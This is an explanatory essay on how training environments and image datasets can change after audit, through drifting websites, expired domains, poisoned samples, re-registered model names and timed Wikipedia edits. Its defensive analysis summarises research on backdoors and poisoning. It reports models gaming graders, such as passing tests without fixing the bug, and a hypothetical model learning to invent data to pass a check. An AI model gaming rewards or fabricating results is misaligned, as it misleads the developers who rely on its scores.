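# Training environments that change after passing audit

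## What an audit of a training environment certifies

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Language models that write code, browse websites or fill in spreadsheets make these attempts inside an environment, which is the software that holds the tasks, tools, starting state and grader. A model learns whatever the grader rewards, even when the grader is wrong, so careful developers inspect an environment before training on it. Many environments also depend on things that keep changing after the inspection, such as websites, software packages, the date and other models. An environment that rightly passed inspection in March can therefore train different behaviour in April, even if nobody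 has changed the files that the inspectors read.

### From task to update

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a code repository with a bug. The task is a prompt to fix the bug. The model reads files, edits them and runs commands. When it stops, the grader runs the repository's tests and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. A rollout is one complete attempt with its score, and the score sets the reward. Other environments imitate an application. For example, in a clone of Airbnb, the model clicks through simulated listings to find the cheapest two-bedroom place for given dates, and the grader checks its answer.

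In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method, the update compares several attempts by the model at the same task. Each attempt gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. Training then makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely. The calculation uses only the rewards, so an attempt that passed by disabling the test and leaving the bug in place gets the same +1.7 as one that fixed the bug.

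If all eight attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

### Who builds environments, and what inspectors check

AI labs often buy the environments they use to train models. Barber and Denain list specialist startups, data suppliers such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, and in-house teams among the sources, along with software companies that probably help build environments around their own products. Their interviewees mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000. Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, profiled a nine-person supplier that simulates financial work. Its chief executive says four of the top five closed-source US labs are paying customers.

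Other environments come from open registries. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a technical report, describes one called the Environments Hub, where contributors publish environments as standalone software packages. Lee (2026), in *The Training Grounds*, reported that it held more than 500. At the Chinese lab DeepSeek, AI agents build environments and an internal platform checks their quality, because the lab found it impractical to build enough by hand, according to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026). In all these arrangements, the people who run the training may never have read all of an environment's code, and they rely on an audit done before the environment is admitted.

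A basic audit confirms that the environment runs and that its grader distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. The automatic checks in *TRON* (2026), a set of visual reasoning environments, give each grader one correct answer, which must score 1.0, and one fixed wrong answer, which must score 0.0. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) also tests for cheating, releasing a task only if honest solutions score 1 and scripted cheats score 0. Three released tasks come with 40 such cheats, from faked test runs to secrets sent out in encoded form. *Tev* (2026), which gives partial credit for progress, requires that all 14 of its attempts to game an environment score zero and that the progress score rise steadily along a reference solution.

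Scripted cheats cover only the tricks that somebody has thought of. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) therefore uses a language model to search for new ones in 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests. The model wrote patches that passed the tests, and Rajan ran each one alongside the reference fix to check for differences in behavior. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) accepted a patch that behaved differently. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. The tests were identical in both cases, so an audit result depends on the auditor's skill as well as on the environment, and a pass from a weak auditor is weaker evidence that the environment is sound.

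Ghosh requires a repaired task to get a new version number and go through the release gate again. This rule treats the certificate as applying to one version, meaning the exact code, data and settings that the auditors inspected. The rule is sound but incomplete, because an environment's behaviour can depend on more than its version.

### Four inputs outside the certified version

Let B stand for an environment's behaviour, meaning everything it shows the model and every score it returns for a given series of actions. Then

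B = f(C, W, D, T, S)

where C is the certified version and the other four letters stand for inputs from outside it.

| Input | Examples | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| W: content fetched from outside | web pages, images, search results | the site's owner, or a new owner |
| D: installed dependencies | software packages downloaded at build or start | the package's maintainers, or anyone who gains their access |
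| T: clock or run counter | today's date, the number of rollouts so far | the passage of time |
| S: state read by the grader | a database, a log, a live page with the expected answer, a remote model acting as judge | earlier rollouts, outside users, the model's provider |

On the day of the audit, the inspectors observe f(C, W₀, D₀, T₀, S₀). On day t of training, the model interacts with f(C, Wₜ, Dₜ, Tₜ, Sₜ). The developer can prove that C is the same on both days by comparing hashes of its files. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. Matching hashes of C don't show whether the other four inputs have changed.

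These dependencies are common. Lee classifies live web search as non-deterministic and notes that two runs of the same trajectory can therefore end differently. Lee also describes EnterpriseOps-Gym, an environment for office work whose 164 database tables persist across attempts, so a model's actions in one task change what it finds in a later one. The model being trained is therefore one of the things that can change S in that environment.

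A designer can prevent some of the inputs from changing. In Ghosh's environments, a proxy intercepts every network request and forwards none, and the grader runs offline on a signed record of the attempt. W then drops out of the formula, and S includes only that record. Pinning each dependency to one exact version similarly keeps D from changing. But cutting off the network would change a task whose purpose is to search the live web.

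If a program waits for a date, an auditor who reads the source may find the instruction to wait, because it is already in C or in an installed package on the day of the audit. Changes to the other inputs may leave no such evidence. More careful reading on audit day cannot reveal an edit that a web page's owner has not yet made or a package release that nobody has yet written.

### What a clean sample proves

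Auditors also run the environment and look at what happens. Suppose that a share p of rollouts is bad, in the sense that the grader rewards a wrong answer or the environment shows the model something it should not. A randomly chosen rollout is clean with probability 1 − p. If the rollouts are independent, n of them are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance that the sample holds at least one bad rollout is

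1 − (1 − p)^n

If a flaw appears in 2% of rollouts, a sample of 100 has a 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, chance of including at least one rollout that shows it. Raising that chance to 95% takes 149 rollouts, and 99% takes 228. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives similar figures for audits of whether researchers understand their own work. At a failure rate of 5%, 45 audits give a 90% chance of catching a failure and 90 audits give 99%. At a failure rate of 25%, 9 and 17 audits are enough.

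The formula also shows how little a clean result rules out. If just under 3% of rollouts are bad, an audit of 100 rollouts still has a one-in-twenty chance of finding none of them. At a rate of 3%, a training run of a million rollouts would contain 30,000 bad ones.

The formula also overstates the chance of catching a fault, because it counts a bad rollout as caught once it is in the sample. A reviewer still has to recognise the fault, a condition that *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) states for its own version of the calculation. Faults can also cluster in particular tasks. If one task in a thousand is broken, a hundred rollouts of a sound task reveal nothing about the broken one, so the auditor has to sample tasks as well as attempts. The same paper shows that random checks do badly against rare faults. If each item has a 10% chance of inspection,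 the check catches at least one of fifty bad items with probability above 0.99, but a single bad item with probability 0.10.

The value of p depends on the model as well as the environment. Rajan's two attackers faced the same tests, and the stronger one found more than twice as many ways to get past them. A model that improves during training may likewise start to exploit a weakness it could not use when the auditors ran their sample.

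All of this assumes that p is about the same during training as on the day of the audit. Suppose instead that p is zero on audit day, but on day 10 somebody changes a page the environment depends on, and from then on one rollout in five is bad. The audit's chance of detection was 1 − (1 − 0)^n, which is zero for any number of rollouts n. Checking twenty rollouts on day 11 would have had about a 99% chance of finding the change. The period between such a change and its discovery is the exposure window, during which the model trains on the changed environment. Only a later check can shorten this window, however large the first audit was, so the value of repeated audits depends on their timing.

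### Time of check to time of use

Security engineers call this gap time of check to time of use (TOCTOU). *CWE-367*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines it as a weakness in which a program checks a resource before using it, but the resource can change in between in a way that invalidates the check. In one of its examples, a program with high privileges checks whether the user may write to a file and then opens the file by name. If an attacker replaces the file with a link to a different one between the two steps, the program opens the wrong file with its own privileges.

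Both steps refer to the file by name, and nothing guarantees that the name still leads to the same file at the second step. Web addresses, package names without a version number and the names of remote models have the same weakness. The file swap has to happen within a moment, but an environment may stay in use for weeks or months after its audit, which leaves far more time for a change.

The 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* calls the general pattern "checked once, trusted forever". In one of its examples, a system checks an add-on package's signature at installation and then relies on that signature every time the package is used.

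MITRE's most basic advice is to skip the check before use. This does not make the state of the resource any more certain, but it limits the "false sense of security" that the check gives. The entry also lists stronger measures, such as locking the resource before the check so that it is the same when it is used. If several processes must share the resource and cannot act on it in one uninterrupted step, MITRE advises shortening the time between check and use, which makes an attack harder but does not remove the problem. It also recommends checking the resource again after use.

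The change need not be an attack. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which applies the idea to agents built on language models, allows either an adversary or some external process to alter the environment between two of the agent's steps. A change that nobody intended as an attack is drift, such as when a shop redesigns its checkout page or a library's new release formats dates differently. Nobody is trying to conceal drift, and it often shows up as a sudden fall in scores. If every attempt at a task now fails, GRPO's advantages are all zero and the main harm is wasted computing time. Barber and Denain report that the company Mechanize estimates the computing cost at around $2,400 per task over a training run.

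Drift does more damage when it lets some attempts pass for the wrong reason. For example, if the live page shows a new price but the grader still expects the old one, a model that reads the page correctly fails, while a model that guesses the old price passes.

Someone who changes an environment on purpose can choose when to do it, keep p small and limit the change to particular conditions. They can also try to make the environment behave well whenever it seems to be under inspection, in which case even a later sample is informative only if the environment cannot distinguish it from ordinary training.

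### How little a deliberate change needs

Two experiments from 2026 give a sense of scale. Both concern backdoors, which are behaviours a model shows only when a particular signal appears in its input. The researchers planted the manipulation before training began in both experiments, so the results are evidence about what a change can do, but not about how it might get past an audit.

In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which fixed rules check answers to problems in mathematics, science or programming. They left the grader unmodified and added 200 poisoned samples to each training set. The sets held about 8,000 mathematics, 13,000 science or 10,000 programming problems, so the poisoned samples made up between 1.5% and 2.4% of each combined set. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 (3, 7 and 14 billion parameters),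 Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B.

When the signal was present, these models gave harmful responses in 61–76% of cases, compared with 11–26% when the same models were trained on clean data. Without the signal, their safety scores and their accuracy on ordinary problems stayed close to normal. A smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, reached 84% after the mathematics training. The defences the team tried lowered the attack's success rate by only about 10% on average. All of these models are small by late-2026 standards, and the experiment does not show how many samples the attack would require on a frontier model.

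The most awkward finding for an auditor is that 200 poisoned samples worked about equally well at every training-set size Guo and colleagues tried. A random draw of 100 tasks from the mathematics set would include at least one poisoned task about 92% of the time. If 200 samples still sufficed among 100,000 tasks, the figure would fall to 18%. A reviewer who saw a poisoned task would have a fair chance of noticing it, since Guo and colleagues concede that their signal is a long passage of instructions and so easier to detect than a short one. But a reviewer can find the samples only if they are already in the set at the time of the audit.

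*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that alters how the simulator responds, without changing or reading the rewards. In robotics, a simulator often receives the agent's action and returns the next state of the simulated world, while the user's own code computes the reward. With the signal in 1% of time steps, agents trained on three simulated robot-control tasks took the attacker's chosen action in 92–98% of the situations containing the signal. On four Atari games, agents did so in 98–99.9% of such situations with a signal rate of 0.3%. Ordinary performance stayed close to that of clean agents on most tasks, and the backdoor carried over to two physical robots.

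These agents are small control networks, and the paper does not test language models, but the result still shows a limit of audits that concentrate on the grader. The reward code was correct throughout, so testing it with honest solutions and scripted cheats would have revealed nothing wrong. Rathbun and colleagues know of no existing defence that applies directly. As an immediate precaution, they recommend simulators whose code the user can inspect, though they note that such inspection is fallible.

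## Image datasets whose web addresses changed owners

In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published the first careful account of training material that changes after review, which they revised in 2024. They examined ten image datasets released between 2010 and 2022, which developers use to train models that recognise or generate pictures. These datasets have no grader or rollouts, but they share a weakness with any environment that reads from the web. Each dataset is a list of web addresses, and other people could change what those addresses returned after the curators had checked them.

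### One address, two pictures

Publishers of image datasets often release only an index of web addresses and captions, because several hundred million pictures are expensive to store and many are under other people's copyright. LAION's *Questions, answered*, a page by the non-profit behind several of the ten datasets, calls the datasets "simply indexes to the internet". LAION downloaded the pictures to score how well each one matched its caption, then discarded them. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset has to download the pictures again.

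Carlini and colleagues named the resulting attack split-view poisoning, because the curator and a later downloader see different things at the same address. Suppose the curator's software fetches a picture of a dog from a small website, and the picture passes every filter. A year later the site's owner stops paying for the domain name. Someone else buys it and puts a different picture at the old address. From then on, everyone who downloads the dataset gets the new picture with the old caption.

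In the formula above, the index is C and the pictures are W. LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion pictures, came with hashes, but LAION computed them from the text of each address and caption, so a hash still matches after the picture at that address has changed.

### What the addresses cost

In August 2022 Carlini and colleagues checked which domains in each dataset had expired. They priced the ones for sale, using July 2023 prices in the revised version, and assumed that an attacker would buy the domains with the lowest cost per picture first. For $60 a year, the attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 pictures) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). The table gives their figures for all ten datasets and the state of each dataset's hashes when the revised version appeared.

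| Dataset | Released | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Cryptographic hashes of the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | added after the study |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 0.55% | at least 0.02% | added after the study |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 0.37% | at least 0.02% | added after the study |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | none |
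| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | added after the study |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | added after the study |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | added after the study |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | none |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | already had them |
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | already had them |

The 2023 version of the study estimated that $1,000 could buy the domains hosting 0.02% to 0.79% of a dataset's images. Older datasets generally have more expired domains, but new ones can also be vulnerable. COYO-700M came out during the study, and on its release day a buyer could already have acquired the domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, long enough for some of the earliest domains to expire.

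Replacing a tiny share of a dataset's pictures can change a model trained on it. Carlini and colleagues trained an image-and-text model on LAION-400M after swapping pictures in their own copy. For each of ten target pictures, they chose a wrong label, such as "apple", and found 1,000 rows that had pictures hosted on cheap domains and captions that already contained the word. They put the target picture in all 1,000 rows, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and left the captions unchanged. The trained model gave the wrong label to six of the ten targets. A similar swap made the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, wrongly flag as indecent about 90% of the harmless pictures they had chosen.

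To find out whether people still downloaded the old datasets, the team bought six expired domains from each, answered every request with "not found" and logged it. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. About 77% of the requests carried the same browser label, which the popular download tool img2dataset sends by default. A hostile domain owner could therefore send the altered picture to dataset downloaders and the original to an auditor who checks the address in a browser.

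Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had attacked a dataset this way. They looked for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In CC-3M they found one, where a speculator's server answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M they found none, although about 175 million of its 408 million pictures had changed within five months of release, a figure that includes small edits because their threshold was strict. They sampled a few thousand of the domains involved and saw nothing malicious. With so many ordinary changes, an attack would be hard to pick out.

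Later indexes decay in the same way. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports on a download of DataComp, an image index from 2023. Of the 371.8 million addresses tried by early April 2026, 76.1% returned a file, 6.4% returned "not found", and 2.9% (10.9 million) had domain names that no longer led anywhere. Not all of those names are for sale, so the 2.9% isn't directly comparable with the expired-domain shares in the table. These figures also don't show how many pictures have changed, since a server that returns the wrong picture still returns a file. *Theia* (2026) describes a harmless version of this problem, in which a site returns an error page instead of a picture and the downloader saves it as an image.

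### What a hash check accepts and rejects

To prevent split-view poisoning, Carlini and colleagues propose adding a hash of each picture to its row in the dataset. The downloader hashes each file it receives and discards the file if the two hashes differ. With a sound cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, a new owner of the domain cannot make a different picture that passes, so the dataset is protected against any swap made after the hashes were computed.

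However, a hash changes when any byte of the file changes, and websites often resize, crop and re-compress their pictures. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC-3M files from 2018 and downloaded the same addresses again in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would have discarded 1.8 million pictures, 62% of those still available, to guard against an attack that the team had not found in the dataset. Because ordinary edits also change the hash, a mismatch is very weak evidence of an attack.

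Checking perceptual hashes, which stay the same when a picture looks the same, would keep most of those files. COYO-700M came with these hashes. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its hash matches the original's, so the check gives little protection against deliberate changes.

This drawback partly explains why adoption of hashes has been uneven. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets added SHA-256 hashes, and the team built an optional check into img2dataset. *DataComp* (2023) included a SHA-256 hash for every picture from the start, labelled "Safeguard for data poisoning". Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, put downloads of the DataComp datasets at 2.2 million, counting smaller subsets. But three large web datasets that appeared after the first version of Carlini and colleagues' study had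 no hashes. LAION-400M's maintainers made its hashes optional because many users preferred a more accurate model to a more secure one.

Publishing hashes also doesn't help unless the downloader checks them. FaceScrub and PubFig had hashes before the study but no official download program. Carlini and colleagues examined six popular scripts for each dataset. Only one of each six could verify the files, and the one for PubFig required a separate step to do so.

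The reviewers who accepted the study for a 2024 security conference complained that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. The team replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection. Both points seem right, since the defence was old and simple but hardly anyone was using it.

A more important limit for an audit is that a hash records whatever was at the address when somebody computed it, whether or not that content was acceptable. In December 2023 the Stanford researcher David Thiel reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset, compared its picture and address hashes with lists from child-protection organisations, and removed 2,236 matching links, many of them probably dead by then (LAION, 2024). It had computed the picture hashes in early 2023 because of Carlini and colleagues'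 study, to stop anyone slipping false samples into the dataset. Illegal pictures that the original index had pointed to would still have passed that check if they were unchanged. The hashes did make the clean-up easier, because LAION could find the links without opening them.

LAION discarded its photos after indexing them, so if somebody swapped a picture before early 2023, the hash may match the replacement rather than the original.

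Storing the pictures avoids the false alarms. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) keeps its own archive of 12 million pictures, which it can do because they are in the public domain. Changes on the original websites therefore don't affect the dataset. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a collection of dog-waste photographs, instead uses content-addressed storage, in which a file's identifier is a hash of its contents, so a changed file has a different identifier.

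### Frontrunning a Wikipedia snapshot

Split-view poisoning requires control of an address for as long as people keep downloading from it. Carlini and colleagues also described frontrunning, which needs control for only minutes. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers often undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic copies of the whole encyclopedia, called snapshots. If a malicious edit is on the page when it is copied, it stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the live page five minutes later.

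The attacker therefore has to know when the copying software will reach a given article. At the time of the study, English Wikipedia started a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month and published live progress figures. Several programs worked in parallel, each going through its share of the articles in numerical order at a nearly constant speed. The whole job took almost a day. If t₀ is the start of the present snapshot and tᵢ the time at which the software copies article i, then

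tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

where "prev" marks the same times in the previous snapshot. If the software reached an article seven hours after the start last time, it will reach it about seven hours after the start this time. Most of these predictions were correct to within about 30 minutes.

An attacker has to time an edit carefully, because a volunteer may undo it if it is made too early and the snapshot will miss it if it is made too late. The team measured the risk of reversal from 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history, in which about 32% of the edits that volunteers reversed had lasted more than an hour. They estimated that an attacker who best balanced the two risks could get a malicious edit into 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot. For 35 other language editions, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so their timing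 is easier to predict.

The team calculated these figures from public records and edited nothing. They expected blocked accounts and limits on editing speed to keep a real attacker well below 6.5%, but the attack could succeed without reaching that figure, even if people noticed it on the live site.

A frontrunner shows bad content when a page is recorded and lets the page return to normal afterwards. Somebody who controls a file that an environment reads can do the reverse, showing good content during inspections and bad content the rest of the time. If inspectors always look on Monday morning, they could see a clean file every week while the model trains on a different one. An unannounced check at a random time would have a one-half chance of catching a file that is bad half the time. The check should also use the same network route and browser label as ordinary training traffic, or the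 server can recognise the inspector.

### Random order and delayed release

One of the two changes Carlini and colleagues proposed to the snapshot is to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker cannot predict when any one of them will be copied. They estimate that volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism. If the copying takes 24 hours, a single edit made during that time has roughly a 10% chance of being on the page when the article is copied. Random order would thus protect about 90% of the articles that an attacker edits once.

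That figure holds only if the attacker gives up after one attempt. Ten successive edits, each lasting 2.5 hours, would cover the whole day. Repeating the same vandalism ten times would probably attract attention, but an attacker with many accounts might manage it on a quiet page.

The other change is to copy each article, wait, and apply any corrections trusted editors make during the wait before releasing the snapshot. The team estimates that volunteers undo about 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day wait would reduce the share that gets through from 50% to 10%. Waiting works less well for articles that few people read, and not at all for changes that no editor recognises as harmful. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the study came out.

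Both measures reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. The equivalent delay for a training environment is to hold each new version of a fetched file for a day or a week before any rollout uses it. This gives other users time to find a problem, but only if there are other users and they are looking for one.

### How much injected text reaches a model

Developers filter web data before training, so text that gets into a snapshot may not reach the model. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) later applied the 6.5% estimate to the training data of OLMo, an open language model. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of that data, so an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of it. In the paper's experiments, an attack that made models produce gibberish in response to a signal survived later safety training when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

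Wikipedia's share is far smaller in newer collections. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a dataset for the same family of models. They therefore studied posting comments on other people's web pages, which requires neither buying a domain nor timing an edit. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Multiplying the three rates gives a probability of about 0.13% that an attempt to plant a comment on a random page reaches the training data.

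Graf and colleagues cite earlier research that found about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor. At a success rate of 0.13% per page, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. Graf and colleagues ruled out online advertisements as a route because the crawler does not save their text. They also trained models to prefer one company over another, but a 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15% of the shift after ordinary instruction training.

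An environment that fetches one file and passes it straight to the grader has no obvious equivalent to filtering on this scale, so the probability that the file is included is close to 1.

### Abandoned names on Hugging Face

Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that abandoned account names on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, create the same weakness as abandoned domain names. Programs request a model from the site by the author's name and the model's name. When an author deletes their account, anyone can register the author's name and upload a different model under the old model's name.

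The change is especially hard to notice if the model had moved to a new owner before the deletion. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new location, so programs keep working. Once somebody else registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same requests return that person's model without an error.

Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this on two commercial platforms. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both offered models from Hugging Face whose author accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one such account name for each platform and uploaded a model containing code that opened a connection back to their own computers. Both platforms deployed the model, which gave the researchers access to the machine running it, although on Google's platform this was a container with limited access. Google had marked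 the models in its list as verified for deployment, and the mark remained after the author account was gone. The researchers also found thousands of public code repositories that requested models under names anyone could re-register.

After Saraf and Balassiano's report in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models with missing authors and blocking their deployment. This shortens the period of risk to about a day, but it may miss a name re-registered between two scans, because the author then exists again. Saraf and Balassiano's more reliable advice is to request one exact commit, a saved version with an identifier computed from its contents, or to keep a private copy. The new owner's repository would not contain the old commit, so the request should fail instead of returning a different model.

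### An answer file fetched at run time

Suppose an environment downloads its reference answers from a supplier's project website whenever a rollout starts. The auditors read the code and find the answers correct. The supplier later closes, the domain lapses, and a stranger buys it. In an image dataset, the stranger would control only the rows that point to that domain, but in this environment a single file may decide the reward for thousands of tasks. If the stranger planted a wrong answer in that file, training would reinforce any attempt that matched it.

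A hash check works much better for this file than it did for CC-3M. A website has no reason to resize or re-compress a list of answers, so mismatches should be rare enough for a person to look at each one. On audit day the developer computes the file's SHA-256 hash and stores it in the certified version. At run time the environment downloads the file, compares its hash with the stored one, and passes those same bytes to the grader. If it downloaded the file again after the check, the grader could receive a different file from the one that was checked.

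After a mismatch, the environment should discard the rollout and alert someone rather than record a score of zero. If some machines still hold the old file while others receive the new one, zeros from the second group would mix with real scores for the same task, and training would push the model away from good behaviour.

Putting the file itself into the certified version is usually simpler than checking its hash. Size and copyright kept the image publishers from doing this, but they are rarely obstacles for a few kilobytes of answers. A copy also keeps working when the website is down, whereas a hash check can only stop the run. Pinning does much the same for software packages. Neither a hash nor a copy will correct an answer that was already wrong at the audit, and neither suits a task that asks about a live website, where the right answer is supposed to change.

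## A computer-use environment built on live websites: OSWorld

OSWorld tests whether models can operate a computer. XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released it in April 2024. In each task, the model receives an instruction and a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) with an internet connection. It might have to number the pages of a document, recolour the background of an image or find a rental car. When it stops, a grader examines the state of the machine and returns a pass or fail. Tasks that involve websites originally used the live sites. A developer can store a copy of an answer file with no drawback, but a website that the model has to use is much harder to store.

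Developers mostly use OSWorld to compare finished models, but it has the same parts as a training environment. Its audit was also unusually thorough. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the team put the tasks through four rounds of checks before release, which took more than 400 hours, or a little over an hour per task. Maintenance took hundreds of hours more. Even so, outside users, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI, had reported about 300 problems by July 2025. About ten people spent roughly two months fixing them, and the lab released the repaired tasks as OSWorld-Verified.

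### Errors at release and changes afterwards

Some of the problems existed on release day, and a better audit could have found them. One task required a purple background but didn't specify the shade. Another required double spacing in two paragraphs, and the grader failed some correct documents because of how they treated the blank line between the paragraphs. A third task was considered impossible until models found an add-on that could do it. In some tasks the set-up script was unreliable. To put the cursor on the ninth line of a document, one script pressed the down key eight times, sometimes before the word processor had finished loading.

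Other problems arose because something changed after the checks. The table matches examples from XLANG Lab to the inputs in the formula for an environment's behaviour.

| What changed | Example | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Page design | Rentalcars.com began loading parts of its pages late | W, and S where the grader reads the page |
| Features | speedtest.net removed its option to export results as a CSV file (a plain-text table) | W |
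| Access | Budget.com introduced CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that screen out robots | W |
| Time | reservation tasks ran out of available dates | T |
| Installed software | Chrome changed the addresses of its settings pages | D |

The lab did not say in its announcement how many of the 300 problems were of each kind. Epoch AI later reviewed each of the 361 tasks it counted and estimated that about 10% rely on live data from the internet. It also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, even after XLANG Lab's repairs. For instance, one task asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the grader also requires a noon pick-up time, which the instruction doesn't mention.

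Epoch AI's example of an especially fragile task asks for the cheapest hotel in New York for two adults next weekend. The grader checks the TripAdvisor page that the model ends up on, using absolute XPaths to locate the parts it needs. An absolute XPath gives a route through the nested blocks of a page, such as "the second block inside the third block of the main column". If TripAdvisor adds a banner above the results, the third block may become the fourth. The grader would then check the wrong part of the page and fail every model, including one that had found the right hotel.

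Websites can also respond differently to different users. Steam timed out for some users, and NBA.com blocked visitors from certain regions. Two laboratories could therefore run the same certified version on the same day and get different results. OSWorld also kept its own starting files and reference answers on Google Drive, which temporarily blocked all downloads whenever too many people fetched them. XLANG Lab has since moved the files to Hugging Face.

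Users often fixed broken tasks in their own copies without telling XLANG Lab, and the lab says some users changed tasks to get higher scores. As the copies diverged, scores from different laboratories became hard to compare.

### What a wrong score teaches

On a benchmark of 361 tasks, one broken grader changes the final score by less than 0.3 percentage points. In training, where every score can change the model, it matters more whether the grader scores too high or too low.

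Call it a false zero when the grader fails a correct attempt, and a false pass when it accepts an incorrect one. Let a be the share of correct attempts that get a false zero and b the share of incorrect attempts that get a false pass. Correct attempts then earn an average reward of 1 − a, and incorrect attempts earn b. The difference is

(1 − a) − b = 1 − a − b

With a perfect grader, the difference is 1. If a and b are both 0.1, it is 0.8, and training still favours correct behaviour, though the scores are noisier. At zero, the grader no longer distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect, and below zero, training favours incorrect behaviour.

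If TripAdvisor changes its layout and the hotel grader fails every attempt, then a is 1 and b is 0. The difference between the pass rates of correct and incorrect attempts is zero, so the model learns nothing from the task. A grader that fails correct attempts and passes some incorrect ones does more harm.

The missing export option on speedtest.net could produce such a case. About 8% of OSWorld's tasks are deliberately impossible, and the model passes by saying so. After speedtest.net removed the option, the honest answer to the export task was also that it could no longer be done, but a grader written earlier would still require a file. Suppose this grader checks only whether the file has the right column headings. In six of eight attempts, the model reports that the option is gone and scores 0. In the other two, it submits a file of invented measurements and scores 1. As in the earlier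 GRPO example, training would reinforce the two attempts that passed, and the model would learn to make up data when a feature is missing. XLANG Lab reports no such behaviour, and the details of this grader are invented, but speedtest.net did remove the export option.

False zeros that occur at random mostly slow training, because they affect good and bad habits alike. In practice, though, they may not be random. If a website shows more CAPTCHAs to visitors who click quickly, training could teach a model to click slowly, whatever the task.

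A false pass can also come from a grader that was too lenient from the start. In one spreadsheet task, the user complains that the cells are too big and asks the model to zoom out a little. Epoch AI found that a model could shrink the sheet to an unreadable 10% and still pass, because the grader checks only that the zoom level has fallen.

### Repairing tasks on the live web

XLANG Lab changed graders rather than instructions wherever it could, to keep new scores comparable with old ones. Many graders had searched the page's code for particular elements. The lab rewrote some to check the page's URL instead, since the URL of a search page often contains the place, dates and sort order. It also added a function that accepts approximately correct URLs. Some document graders now give partial credit, and a grader for PDF images uses perceptual hashes.

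Looser matching reduces false zeros but can increase false passes. If a car-hire site starts showing a CAPTCHA at the address where the results used to be, a grader that checks only the address could pass a model that never saw the results. Anyone who loosens a grader should therefore run the wrong answers from the original audit through it again.

For dates, the lab improved the code that calculates them relative to the day of the attempt. A grader that checks for 10 June 2024 soon becomes useless, but one that calculates "the 10th of next month" can work for years. Such a grader depends on the clock by design, and auditors can test it by setting the machine to several dates, including the last day of a month and of a year. The lab also extended booking periods from four months to eight or more and replaced venues that no longer had places. These tasks will last longer, but they still depend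 on booking calendars that the lab doesn't control.

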